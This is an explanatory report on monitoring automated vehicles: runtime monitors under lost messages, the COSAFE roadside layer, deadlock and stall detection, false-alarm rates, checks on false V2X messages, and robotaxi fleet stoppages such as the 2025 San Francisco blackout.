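Late messages can prevent a monitor from reaching a definite verdict. *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay* (Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which event a must happen within 10 milliseconds and event b must not happen in the first 20. The monitor receives the message about a at 17.3 milliseconds and the message about b at 27.1. The system can have met the requirement only if the first message took at least 7.3 milliseconds and the second took less than 7.1. If delays vary by less than 0.2 milliseconds between messages, both cannot be true, so the monitor can report a violation without knowing the actual delay. If delays can vary by 0.3 milliseconds, the verdict may remain unknown.

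Missing messages are a bigger problem. Suppose a monitor reports a circular wait once it has three messages: car A has waited 30 seconds for car B, B has waited 30 seconds for car C, and C has waited 30 seconds for A. The first two arrive, but the third does not. Either the network lost C's message, or C sent none because it is not waiting. The monitor has the same two messages in both cases, so if it has to decide whether there is a circular wait, it will be wrong in one of them.

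In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) use this argument to prove that if messages can be lost, no monitor that depends on several vehicles can always give a definite, correct answer on time. A trustworthy monitor with a deadline must therefore be able to report "unknown". They most want to prevent false all-clears, in which a monitor reports no violation because it never received the evidence of one.

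Two simple measures let a monitor detect missing evidence. If each car numbers its messages, a gap in the numbers reveals a lost message, as it does in a log. No later number follows the last message, so its loss leaves no gap. Each car therefore also sends a short beacon at regular intervals with the highest number it has used. If the beacon does not arrive, the monitor marks that car's data as unavailable.

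Kekatos and colleagues tested this on a surveillance swarm of four robots. Over nine incidents, an ordinary central monitor gave three false all-clears, monitors that each covered a single robot gave nine, and the monitor with numbering and beacons gave none. In a further test, leaving out the beacons produced false all-clears in 25 of 72 checks and reduced the data sent by less than 7%, so saving bandwidth is a poor reason for an operator to omit them.

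A vehicle that leaves the area also has to announce its departure, since otherwise the monitor cannot distinguish it from one whose radio has failed. The cars should number their own messages, because if a roadside unit numbers them and then breaks down, the numbers that would have revealed the loss may disappear too. Even with the cars' own numbers, the monitor may give a false all-clear until the next message reveals the gap. Kekatos and colleagues avoid this by attaching to each verdict the latest time for which every car's data is complete, as in "no violation up to 14:03:20".

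These methods assume that the messages that do arrive are true, and false messages require different checks. The swarm was also small, and some tests simulated its communications.

### How COSAFE works

Wang and colleagues built COSAFE, a roadside safety layer that monitors vehicles and intervenes to prevent collisions and circular waits. It repeats the following steps several times a second.

1. Each participating car plans its own path as usual. It sends the roadside unit that path, its position, heading and speed, and a compressed top-down picture of what its sensors detect.
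2. The roadside unit merges these pictures with the data from its own sensors. It then predicts where everyone will be over the next three seconds, using the submitted paths for participating cars and its own forecasts for pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers.
3. It tests the predicted scene for four hazards and flags the participating cars involved.
4. For each flagged car, it generates several possible paths, including one that simply brakes. It discards those that leave the road or hit other traffic, and looks for the best combination in which the flagged cars do not obstruct one another.
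5. It sends each flagged car its new path, which the car follows in place of its own. The other cars carry on with their original plans.

For the collision test, the unit draws a box around each road user, adds a safety margin, and checks whether any two boxes overlap at the same future moment. A car fails the stop-signal test if its path enters the zone of a red light or stop sign without stopping there. The deadlock test checks for cars that are waiting for one another. The stalling test checks for a car that has been stationary for some time but is not at a red light or stop sign and is not waiting for another road user.

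In step 4, the unit also stores which car it signaled to yield. Without this record, it might switch priority back and forth between the two cars, and both would keep stopping and starting. If it finds no workable combination of paths, it sends a brake command to all the flagged cars.

### Finding a deadlock among three cars

Suppose three roads meet at a junction without signals, in a country where people drive on the right and give way to traffic from the right. Cars A, B and C arrive at the same moment, one on each road, and are all due to turn left. B is on A's right, C is on B's right, and A is on C's right, so each car obeys the rule by waiting for another, and none of them moves.

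The arrows described earlier, from each stationary car to the one it is waiting for, form a loop:

A → B → C → A

The monitor starts at any car and follows the arrows. If it returns to a car it has already visited, it has found a cycle, and the cars in the cycle cannot move until at least one of them changes its plan. If C were waiting for a pedestrian instead, the arrows would run from A to B to C and end at the pedestrian, forming a queue that clears once the pedestrian has crossed. With more cars, a car may have several arrows, and the monitor tries each in turn.

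Finding the cycle is easy, but the monitor has to infer the arrows unless the cars report why they have stopped. *STCLocker* (2025), a program that searches simulations for deadlocks, draws an arrow from one car to another if the first has stopped and their intended movements conflict. COSAFE similarly draws an arrow from a stationary car to any road user whose predicted path overlaps the path the car was planning before it stopped.

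Under COSAFE's rule, any two stationary cars with overlapping paths form a cycle, because overlap is mutual. If car A is waiting for car B, and B is waiting for a long line of schoolchildren to cross, the rule can report a deadlock even though B, and then A, can move once the children have crossed.

A search for cycles can also miss a real blockage. KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the street in the case described earlier was a dead end, so the three cars were preventing people from leaving. If the two that had touched were waiting for staff rather than for each other, a search based on the cars' true reasons for waiting would find no cycle, even though the street was completely blocked. A monitor therefore needs the stalling test as well.

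Both tests are needed even when the coordination rules are good. *A-DRIVE* (2022) points out that deadlocks can occur even when a cooperation protocol works properly. On a long single-track lane, for example, two cars may be too far apart to detect or contact each other until both have entered, and then one has to back out. Industry practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) considered deadlock tests less critical than collision tests, but thought deadlock tests might matter more where many automated vehicles operate together. Cities with several robotaxi fleets are already close to this.

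### What the COSAFE tests found

Wang and colleagues tested COSAFE with seven driving systems in InterDrive, a simulation benchmark in which two to eight automated cars share a road with human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists. Its 46 routes force the cars into conflicts at junctions, merges and lane changes. With COSAFE, violations across all seven systems fell from 492 to 60 (87.80%). Collisions fell by 92% and deadlocks by 68%, and failures to stop at signals disappeared.

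Two weak driving systems, UniAD and VAD, account for 275 of the 371 original collisions, so they strongly influence the headline figure. Without them, violations still fell by 82%. When cars with three different driving systems shared each route, violations fell from 79 to 17.

The comparison with ARGUS, a safety layer that protects each car separately, is the best evidence for monitoring cars as a group. ARGUS works with three of the seven systems.

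| Driving system | Collisions: no layer | Collisions: ARGUS | Collisions: COSAFE | Deadlocks: no layer | Deadlocks: ARGUS | Deadlocks: COSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| UniAD | 142 | 25 | 12 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| VAD | 133 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 5 |

ARGUS prevented most of the collisions but nearly tripled the deadlocks, from 14 to 40, because each car yielded regardless of what the others were doing. An examiner who counted only collisions would have missed the added deadlocks. COSAFE also increased deadlocks on VAD. Wang and colleagues explain that some cars were already too close together to resolve the conflict by driving forward, and COSAFE cannot make a car reverse. It made them all brake, which prevented a crash but left them stuck.

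The researchers then removed or replaced parts of COSAFE, using TCP only. Without the deadlock and stalling tests, collisions stayed at 2, but deadlocks rose to 9, more than twice as many as with no safety layer. When the roadside unit had only its own sensors' data, there were 14 collisions. The roadside unit therefore depends heavily on the cars' data, and would probably achieve much less if most cars ignored it.

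The COSAFE experiments also delayed or deleted messages from the roadside unit to the cars. TCP had 34 violations without COSAFE and 3 with COSAFE and undisturbed messages. With COSAFE running, it had 8 violations when messages were delayed by a quarter of a second, 12 when they were delayed by half a second, and 8 when 30% of them were missing. The experiments did not disturb messages from the cars to the unit, where gaps in the evidence would arise. COSAFE's tests also have no "unknown" verdict, so a car is either flagged or free to continue.

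Wang and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The main experiments assume that messages arrive on time and that every participating car obeys. Errors in perceiving the scene caused most of the remaining failures. The four tests do not cover hazards such as illegal U-turns, faulty sensors and failed brakes. All the evidence comes from one simulation benchmark.

### The F3 score

COSAFE's score for identifying unsafe cars, an F3 of 0.930, combines two measures. Precision is the share of interventions that were necessary, which averaged 0.836. Recall is the share of violations that COSAFE tried to prevent, which averaged 0.943. So about one intervention in six was unnecessary, and COSAFE missed about one violation in 18. The formula is

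F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

The 3 means that recall counts as three times as important as precision, and the formula uses the square of this weight, 9. This weighting is reasonable when a missed collision is much worse than unnecessary braking, but it can hide many false alarms. A monitor that caught every violation but was wrong in half of its interventions would still score 0.909. A reviewer should therefore ask for precision and recall separately.

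Wang and colleagues drove the same routes without COSAFE and counted an intervention as necessary if a violation followed within three seconds in that run. This comparison is only approximate, because the two runs diverge once COSAFE changes one car's path. Testers cannot use this method on a real street, because they cannot repeat the same traffic without the monitor.

### Why most alarms can be false

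Precision also depends on how often hazards occur. InterDrive's routes are full of conflicts, whereas most moments on an ordinary street are harmless. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is hazardous, and a monitor detects 95% of hazardous scenes but also raises an alarm in 1% of harmless ones. In a million scenes, it would detect 95 of the 100 hazards and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 106 would be real.

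If a scene lasts ten seconds, a roadside unit at one junction assesses 8,640 scenes a day and raises about 87 alarms, of which fewer than one is real. Staff who receive them will soon stop looking at them. If the monitor makes cars brake, it will cause about 86 unnecessary stops a day, some of which may lead to rear-end collisions.

One remedy is a persistence rule, under which the monitor raises an alarm only if several checks in a row find the same hazard. Another is to require a second sensor to confirm the first. The table shows the effect of both on a million scenes, assuming each sensor has the error rates above and a scene lasts long enough for three checks.

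| Rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, one sensor | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| Three checks in a row, independent errors | 86 | 1 | Nearly all |
| Three checks in a row, each false alarm has a 50% chance of recurring at the next check | 86 | 2,500 | 1 in 30 |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 90 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |
| Two sensors, the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

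The rows that assume independent errors are too optimistic for most real systems. A camera that mistakes a parked lorry for a stalled robotaxi will probably make the same mistake a second later, and low sun can dazzle two cameras at once. A radar and a camera are less likely to fail for the same reason. An operator that claims a large benefit from a second sensor should show how often both sensors were wrong at the same time.

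Persistence rules, which require a condition to last for a set time before an alarm goes off, suit deadlocks because deadlocks last. If the Miami Beach standoff lasted no longer than the 21-second video, an alarm with a 30-second rule would have been correct not to go off. COSAFE likewise counts a car as stalled only after it has been stationary for a set period. It cannot wait like this when a collision may be two seconds away. It keeps a car flagged for a short time after the last sign of danger, which prevents its orders from rapidly switching on and off but makes unnecessary interventions longer.

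The rule can also depend on the consequences of the alarm. A single check may be enough to save a recording for later review, but an order to brake could require confirmation from a second sensor if there is time to get it.

### Observing and intervening

Some monitors can intervene as well as report what they detect. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, show how this works for one car with a faulty cruise control. The car must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front, but its controller keeps sending commands to accelerate, which would break the limit if nothing intervened. A separate program between the controller and the car can delay a command, block it or insert one of its own. It delays the first acceleration until the gap has grown to 100 metres. Later it inserts a command to hold a steady speed, blocks another acceleration,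 and finally inserts a command to slow down.

Intervening is riskier when one monitor directs several cars. In one test on TCP, Wang and colleagues let COSAFE choose the best path for each flagged car separately, without checking that the paths were compatible. The test produced 82 collisions, compared with 21 when there was no safety layer. A passive monitor with the same flaw would have produced bad reports, but it would not have caused crashes.

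The roadside unit also becomes a shared point of failure. If it stops transmitting, COSAFE's cars return to their own plans, which limits the damage. But if it keeps sending orders while using an outdated map or a misaligned camera, the same error can affect every car at the junction. A fault in software shared by many roadside units could affect cars at many junctions, as in fleet-wide halts, which need separate tests.

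Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Suppose a city's roadside unit orders a robotaxi to move left, and the robotaxi hits a cyclist. The manufacturer can argue that the car's original plan was safe. The city can argue that the car should have detected the cyclist, and the unit's supplier can argue that another car sent the unit poor data. The city may also have to investigate an accident that its equipment helped cause. An investigator would need the car's original plan, the order that replaced it, the hazard that triggered the order, and the path the car actually took.

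A cautious regulator could first require a trial in which the monitor records the orders it would give but sends none. Examiners could then count the false alarms and see how many hazards the cars resolved by themselves. Such a trial cannot show how traffic would react to the orders, so examiners would still have to test that on a track or in a simulation.

### Checking recordings afterwards

Much of this work does not have to happen in real time. In *Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Schallau, Schmid and colleagues recorded three one-tenth-scale model cars driving 30 laps of an oval track in a platoon. The cars exchanged radio messages about their position and speed. The researchers merged the data into one timeline and cut it wherever a car switched between speeding up and slowing down, which gave 673 segments for the second car and 622 for the third.

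A program then labelled each segment with its circumstances, such as "exit of the wide curve, low speed, large gap", and checked whether the cars had met a list of requirements. The labels allow failures to be sorted by circumstances, which can point to a cause that a plain list of failures would not show.

The cars broke the limit on hard braking 64 times, mostly in or just before the tight curve. They had entered it too fast because each car copied the one ahead without adjusting to the shape of the track. As a result, the third car fell too far behind three times. Another check failed 126 times because of a programming error. The cars were supposed to send a message whenever their speed changed by more than a small amount, but they did so only when they sped up. Nobody had known about this error, and a test that looked only for collisions might not have found it.

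Schallau and colleagues caution that real sensor data would be less reliable than theirs, which came from a very precise camera system tracking model cars. They also set several thresholds from their own experience. The method finds only problems that occur during recording, and eight minutes on a test track cover very few situations.

A regulator could apply the same method to a fleet. It would collect the recordings of all the fleet's vehicles in one district, extract every period in which two or more of them stood still close together, label each period with the type of junction, the traffic and the software version, and search it for cycles. The logs would include messages that arrived too late for a live monitor, so some "unknown" verdicts would become definite. If the regulator later adopted a stricter limit, it could recheck the old recordings.

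To find out whether a type of junction is a real problem, the regulator also has to count how often vehicles pass through it without trouble. Twenty deadlocks in a month at junctions without signals are alarming if the fleet crossed such junctions 1,000 times, but much less so if it crossed them a million times.

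## Checking the messages vehicles send one another

COSAFE's search for circular waits can give a wrong verdict if a car has sent a false position, even when the search itself works correctly. Suppose a car approaching a junction broadcasts that it is 40 metres away and will let another car go first. An examiner has to establish who sent the message, whether the car really was 40 metres away, and whether it then gave way. Proving the sender's identity doesn't establish the other two, and a car that reports its position accurately may still fail to give way.

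### Certificates and pseudonyms

In many V2X systems, each vehicle regularly broadcasts its position, speed, acceleration and heading. European standards call these broadcasts cooperative awareness messages. Farrell, Bradbury and colleagues explain in *Security-Minded Verification of Cooperative Awareness Messages* that vehicles send them unencrypted so that every vehicle in range can read them, but add a digital signature.

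The receiver checks a message's signature with the sender's public key. The receiver has probably never encountered this sender before and needs a reason to accept its key, so the sender attaches a certificate, a short file in which an authority confirms that the key belongs to an authorised vehicle or roadside unit. The check fails if someone alters the message in transit or signs it with a key that has no certificate.

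If a car used the same certificate for years, anyone with a few receivers could track it. The European design therefore gives each car a long-term certificate for dealing with the authorities and a supply of short-term ones, called pseudonym certificates, for use on the road. The car switches between pseudonyms as it drives. A receiver can verify that an authorised vehicle sent a message, but not which one. To prove that a particular robotaxi sent it, an investigator needs the operator's records or help from the authorities that issued the certificates.

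Pseudonyms give vehicles only limited protection from tracking. *CAMASA* (2026) presents more than 40 million awareness messages recorded in real city traffic and reconstructs over 100,000 kilometres of vehicle paths, although the vehicles kept changing their identifiers. A car that changes its identifier between two messages usually reappears where its old path would have continued. An examiner could use this to follow vehicles through a district without learning who owns them, but a stalker could also use it to follow someone.

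### What misbehaviour detection compares

*VeReMi Extension*, a dataset for testing detectors, starts from the premise that an authentic message is not necessarily correct. A car with a faulty satellite receiver signs a wrong position just as it would sign the right one, and someone who has obtained a genuine key can use it to sign invented messages.

Misbehaviour detection means checking whether the content of V2X messages is plausible and consistent with other evidence. In *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021), the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an industry association of vehicle makers, suppliers and research organisations, lists about a dozen checks on awareness messages. The table groups the main ones and adds a check against the receiver's own sensors.

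| Check | What the receiver compares | A false message that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Speed, acceleration, turning rate and distance, each with a maximum | Any false value below the maximum |
| Consistency over time | Each message with the same sender's earlier ones | A position with the same error in every message |
| Map and other messages | The claimed position with roads, buildings and other vehicles' claimed positions | A false position on an empty stretch of road |
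| Own sensors | The claimed position with what the receiver's cameras and radar detect | A false position behind a building |

For passenger cars, the consortium's members agreed to treat a speed above 70 metres per second (252 km/h) as implausible, along with any acceleration or braking above 12 m/s². These limits are high enough that a genuine car should never exceed them. FORESEEN's *Report on the use case and requirement definitions* (2026), from a research project on detecting attacks in platoons, uses a much narrower range and flags any acceleration outside −4 to +3 m/s² as non-physical. That range may suit a simulated platoon that cruises steadily, but an ordinary car making an emergency stop on a dry road brakes at about 8 m/s². A detector with this limit would therefore reject messages from cars making emergency stops, which are the messages other vehicles most need to receive.

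### A position that implies an impossible acceleration

Suppose a receiver gets three messages from one car on a straight road, half a second apart.

| Time | Claimed position | Claimed speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0 m | 20 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 20 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 26 m | 20 m/s |

The positions imply an average speed of 20 m/s in the first half-second and 32 m/s in the second. Both are far below the 70 m/s limit, so a speed check finds nothing wrong. But a car can only gain 12 m/s in half a second by accelerating at 24 m/s², twice the agreed maximum. In symbols, with positions x₁, x₂ and x₃ and an interval of Δt seconds,

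a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt² = (26 − 20 + 0) / 0.25 = 24 m/s²

The claimed speed also does not match the last position, because a car travelling at a steady 20 m/s would have reached 20 metres, not 26.

Before calling the message false, the examiner has to allow for honest errors. If each position may be wrong by up to e metres, the calculated acceleration may be wrong by up to 4e/Δt², which is 16e here. The examiner can therefore be sure that the true acceleration exceeds 12 m/s² only if each position is accurate to within 0.75 metres. Satellite positioning is often less accurate than that between tall buildings, where these messages would be suspicious but not impossible.

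Shorter intervals make the problem much worse. With ten messages a second, errors of only 3 centimetres can make a parked car appear to accelerate at 12 m/s². One remedy is to compare messages sent further apart. Another, which the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium describes, uses the accuracy estimate that each sender includes in its messages. The check then returns a number between 0 (certainly implausible) and 1 (no sign of misbehaviour) instead of a pass or fail. This improves detection, although a dishonest sender could overstate its inaccuracy to make a false position look acceptable.

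An error that is the same in every message cancels out of the formula. This helps keep cars that report their measured positions from failing the check, because satellite errors usually change slowly. But a car can also pass while reporting itself 20 metres ahead of its true position in every message. When a car fails, the numbers cannot show whether the cause was a broken receiver, a programming error or a deliberately false report.

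### Checking messages against the receiver's sensors

The receiver's own sensors can expose a constant error. FORESEEN records the gap between two platoon vehicles both by radar and from their satellite positions. If the radar measures 15 metres and the positions imply 35, at least one of those figures is wrong.

However, radio messages are most useful when they concern vehicles the receiver's sensors cannot detect, and the receiver cannot use its sensors to check those messages. *Combining Detection and Verification for Secure Vehicular Cooperation Groups* (Asplund, 2019) describes a car waiting to join a main road where a building blocks its view. It relies on another car to report which vehicles are near the junction, but that car has overlooked one that has no working radio. Every vehicle on the list exists and every position is correct, but the list is incomplete, so the waiting car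 may pull out into danger.

Asplund therefore separates detecting a wrong list from verifying a correct one. If a detector raises no alarm, the list may be correct, or the car may have too little information to find the error. His program checks the list against every physical arrangement of vehicles that fits the car's information, and the car can rely on the list only if it is correct in all of them. In his tests, the program verified correct lists about as well as it detected wrong ones. An examiner should ask whether a message checker separates the two cases, much as a runtime monitor does with its "unknown" verdict, or treats the absence of an alarm as proof that the list is correct.

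### Reports to a central authority

A receiver may get messages from a suspicious car for only a few seconds. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium describes a process in which the receiver collects the messages that failed its checks and sends them to a central misbehaviour authority. The authority repeats the checks, combines all reports about the same sender, and classifies it as faulty, malicious or genuine. If necessary, it can have the sender's certificates revoked.

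The reporting car signs with a pseudonym too, and the authority should not be able to link anyone's pseudonyms to a long-term identity. This protects drivers' privacy but makes it harder to notice that ten mild reports about ten pseudonyms concern the same car.

Each car also has to decide which failed checks are worth reporting. In dense traffic it may receive up to 1,000 awareness messages a second. Even if its checks wrongly flagged only one message in 100,000, it would raise 36 false alarms an hour. Some programs therefore report a sender only after several suspicious messages.

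Others use machine learning to weigh the results of the checks. In simulations run by a French research project, SCA, some of these programs were slightly better than fixed rules but took about 800 times as long. They also need a lot of training data and may need retraining when a new kind of false message appears. SCA's researchers concluded that well-calibrated checks with a fixed rule were more suitable for a first deployment. They warned that the authority must expect both false reports and missed ones.

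Such an authority could be very useful to an outside observer because its records would cover vehicles of every make. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) specifies the technical format for vehicles' reports to the authority. But the European certificate policy it cites, from June 2018, left the requirements for the reporting system to a later release. Before a city relies on these reports, it should therefore ask whether anyone is collecting the ones from its streets. It should also ask whether the current format resolves the problems described in *Misbehaviour Reporting in ETSI ITS Standard Considered Broken* (Yoshizawa and Preneel, 2022), which concerned an earlier version.

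Roadside units need their own checks, because a unit that sends false data can mislead every car at a junction. The consortium noted in 2021 that nobody had assessed how well the proposed checks work on these units.

### Tests on public datasets

Researchers usually test detectors on simulated messages, because a simulator records every vehicle's true position. Many use VeReMi, a public dataset that now has three versions.

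*VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) is the newest dataset for testing detectors of false messages. It simulates city and motorway traffic around Ingolstadt at two and seven in the morning, with normal, cautious and aggressive drivers. A fifth of the vehicles send false messages of 15 types, including shifted positions, feigned braking and invented traffic jams. Vehicles change their pseudonyms, and their sensors make errors. The training and test recordings come from different parts of the map, so a detector cannot succeed by memorising the roads. Hermann and colleagues found these attacks harder to detect than those in the previous version, so a high score on the older data is easier to achieve.

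A single accuracy figure can also mislead. *VeReMi_Extension*, a labelled file made from the older data, contains 3,194,808 records, of which 59.5% are normal. A program that called every record normal would be right 59.5% of the time but detect nothing. A reviewer should ask what share of false messages the detector caught and what share of true messages it wrongly flagged.

Those rates should also be reported separately for each type of false message. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026), for example, tests on five types from VeReMi: a position that never changes, a position with a constant offset, random positions, random speeds, and correct data sent late. Random positions are easy to catch because they jump about, but a constant offset passes the acceleration check described above. If the types were equally common, a detector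 that always caught the other four and always missed the offset would still catch 80% of the false messages.

*VeReMi NextGen* counts a message as false only if it differs from the truth by more than a set threshold. A car that exaggerates by slightly less than that counts as honest, even though a small exaggeration may be enough to win priority at a junction.

These tests also cannot show how much harm an undetected false message does. Hermann and colleagues insert the false messages after the traffic simulation has finished, so no vehicle reacts to them. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) notes that researchers likewise run detectors on the original VeReMi only after the simulation. It describes a dataset that also records each vehicle's decisions, its driving commands and the effect on traffic. A regulator needs this information because a missed message that slows one car slightly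 otherwise counts the same as one that blocks a junction.

### Comparing what several vehicles perceive

Vehicles can also share lists of the objects they detect, such as pedestrians and parked lorries. Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues (2024), in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, propose using these lists to check whether a vehicle's perception is failing. Suppose three cars and a roadside unit have a clear view of the same crossing, and the unit and two of the cars report a pedestrian but the third car does not. A monitor combines the reports into a common picture of the scene, detects that the third car has missed the pedestrian, and can have a backup system take over.

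Their paper presents an early concept and a plan for testing it. The researchers would simulate a complex scene, deliberately delete some detections, and check whether the monitor flags the omissions. They also discuss where the monitor should run. A monitor inside the car has access to more data but competes with the driving software for computing power. One in a roadside computer is independent of the car but has only the data the car transmits and may respond too late.

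The proposal depends on the vehicles having different designs. If three cars each miss one pedestrian in 20, and their errors are independent, all three miss the same pedestrian only once in 8,000 cases. Three robotaxis from one fleet run the same software and may all miss the same person for the same reason. The common picture is then wrong too, and a car that did detect the pedestrian may appear faulty. An examiner should therefore give more weight to agreement between different makes than to agreement within a fleet.

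Later work has looked at vehicles that deliberately share false data. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) assumes that the receiver can trust none of the other vehicles in advance, and tests a defence on a public dataset of simulated laser scans. The defence needed an average of 2.5 extra comparisons per scene, compared with 7.1 and 6.7 for two earlier methods. Fewer comparisons make such checks easier to run while driving, but this count does not measure how many false objects the defence misses.

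### False claims of urgency

Some false messages are meant to get the sending car to its destination sooner. Asplund describes a car that is waiting to enter a busy roundabout and broadcasts the position of a car that does not exist. Another driver's car slows down for the nonexistent car, and the first car enters the gap. The second car's sensors may show an empty road, but they could be faulty, and even a brief hesitation leaves enough room. Asplund calls a single case fairly harmless, but warns that many cars doing this could cause congestion.

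A car could also exaggerate its urgency. If a junction lets the most urgent car go first, every operator has a reason to describe all its trips as urgent. Sensors cannot disprove such a claim because urgency is not a physical quantity.

One solution is to make exaggeration costly. Suppose two cars reach a junction together, and each reports how much it would pay to avoid waiting ten seconds. The car with the higher report goes first and pays the amount the other car reported. Car A reports its true value, 30 cents, and car B's true value is 20 cents. If B reports 20, it waits and pays nothing, but if it reports 40, it goes first and pays 30 cents for something worth 20 to it. A gains nothing by exaggerating either, because its report does not affect the price it pays. The economist William Vickrey described this kind of auction in 1961.

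The rule is weaker when one operator runs several of the cars. Suppose it runs A and B. A reports the highest value, B reports 20 cents, and a third car, C, reports 10 cents. If only the first place is for sale, A should pay 20 cents, the next-highest report. The operator can cut A's price to 10 cents by having B report nothing, so an examiner must check the reports of all the operator's cars together. Auctions also sell priority to the highest bidder, which critics such as Mladenovic and McPherson oppose.

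Other rules need no payment. A junction can ignore the cars' claims and let them through in the order its own sensors detect them. It can accept claims of urgency only from ambulances and other vehicles whose certificates allow it. Or each car can have a small weekly allowance of such claims, so that using one on a trip to the shops leaves fewer for a trip to the hospital.

If vehicles can still claim urgency, an examiner can look for patterns in their claims. A passenger's emergency does not depend on whether another car is waiting at the next junction. If a fleet's cars claim urgency at 2% of junctions where they are alone and at 15% of junctions where other cars are waiting, at the same time of day and in the same district, the operator should have to explain the difference.

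### Comparing stated intentions with paths

An examiner can easily check whether a car did what it announced if the car announced its plan in a fixed format. If it announced a move into the left lane within five seconds, its recorded positions show whether it moved. Plans can change for good reasons, so the examiner should count only the plans the car abandoned without sending a correction. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium suggests a similar check for hazard warnings, in which receivers check whether the sender behaves as if the hazard were real. A car that warns of an obstacle and then drives through the same spot at full speed has probably sent a false warning.

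Some future systems may not use fixed message formats. Two AI models trained to drive together can develop their own code of numbers with no published meaning. An examiner can still record the messages and the paths the cars then take, and test whether the messages predict the paths. If a car gives way after 95% of the messages it sends with a certain pattern, the pattern probably means that the car will wait. In a simulator, the examiner can also replace one message with another and see whether the receiving car changes its path. A regulator could make this much easier by requiring each car to log its plan in a standard format alongside each message.

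If the cars use ordinary language, the examiner can compare their words with their paths. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tried this on one car at a time. They used Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA driving model that writes a short explanation, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light", and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. They collected 150 explanations and the accompanying paths in a simulator built from recordings of real drives.

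They first judged whether each explanation was a sound basis for a check, meaning that it matched the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Fifty explanations failed, 43 of them because they relied on something the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle described as ahead that was actually in the next lane. Explanations were sound in 40 of 52 cases about following another vehicle, 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about yielding. The numbers are small, but vehicles would most need to negotiate lane changes and yielding.

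Among the 100 sound explanations, the planned path did not match the words in 26 cases. Such mismatches are hard to detect automatically, partly because a curved road can make a matching path look wrong. In one case, the model announced a small move to the left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended more than 6 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved to the right. Relative to the lane, the car had moved left as announced, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Yu and colleagues therefore compared three monitors. The table gives the results with Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model that judged each case.

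| Monitor | Mismatches caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of phrases and movements | 9 | 13 |
| Language model with the path only | 18 | 15 |
| Language model with the path relative to the lane | 21 | 4 |

Mismatched paths were also unsafe more often than matching ones (7 of 26, compared with 2 of 74). The method is currently better suited to recordings than to live traffic, because Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times a second. With one slower language model, the monitor needed nearly 4 seconds per plan. A specialised model answered in about a tenth of a second but raised 22 false alarms.

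These rates come from one driving model in one simulator, on scenes the researchers chose for variety, so rates in real traffic could be quite different. One person labelled most of the cases. The monitor compares the explanation with the planned path, so an examiner would still have to check whether the car followed that path.

The explanation may not be the real reason for the car's behaviour. *VLADriveBench*, a study cited by Yu and colleagues, found that Alpamayo 1.5's explanations influence its driving, while those of another model, ORION, do not. This matters less when judging whether a car kept its word, because a promise to give way is useful to other cars if the car reliably keeps it, whatever process produced the words.

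None of this can show whether two vehicles have agreed. Alpamayo's explanations are not messages to other cars, and the test compared each car's words only with its own path. Suppose two cars at a junction both announce "I will wait for the other car", and both wait. The monitor raises no alarm because each car's path matches its words, but the junction stays blocked. Or suppose two cars agree that one will go "after the white van", but each identifies a different van. They may collide even though both do what they announced.

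The best monitor also receives no data on the positions of other vehicles, so it can only estimate from the car's own speed whether the car is keeping its distance. To check an agreement, an examiner needs the messages from both cars and a record of how each car interpreted the result: which car goes first, where the other waits, and when the agreement expires. The examiner should compare the two records with each other before comparing either one with the path its car took.

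## Detecting failures that stop a whole fleet

Vehicles can fail together without exchanging any messages. A common-cause failure is one fault or event that makes many vehicles fail at once, such as the breakdown of a server that every car in a fleet depends on. Between December 2025 and July 2026, large numbers of robotaxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco, then in Wuhan, then in San Francisco again. Each time, people on the street noticed long before anyone outside the company could explain the stoppage.

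### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes posted videos of Waymos stopping abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of a junction. The videos showed that many cars had the same problem, but not why. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith suggested three explanations: the cars had lost wireless contact with the company's assistants, the cars had rejected the assistants' advice, or the company could not handle so many requests at once.

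Three days after the blackout, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may proceed. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but Waymo confirmed that so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed. The cars therefore stopped because they all depended on the same limited number of people, not because of the blackout alone.

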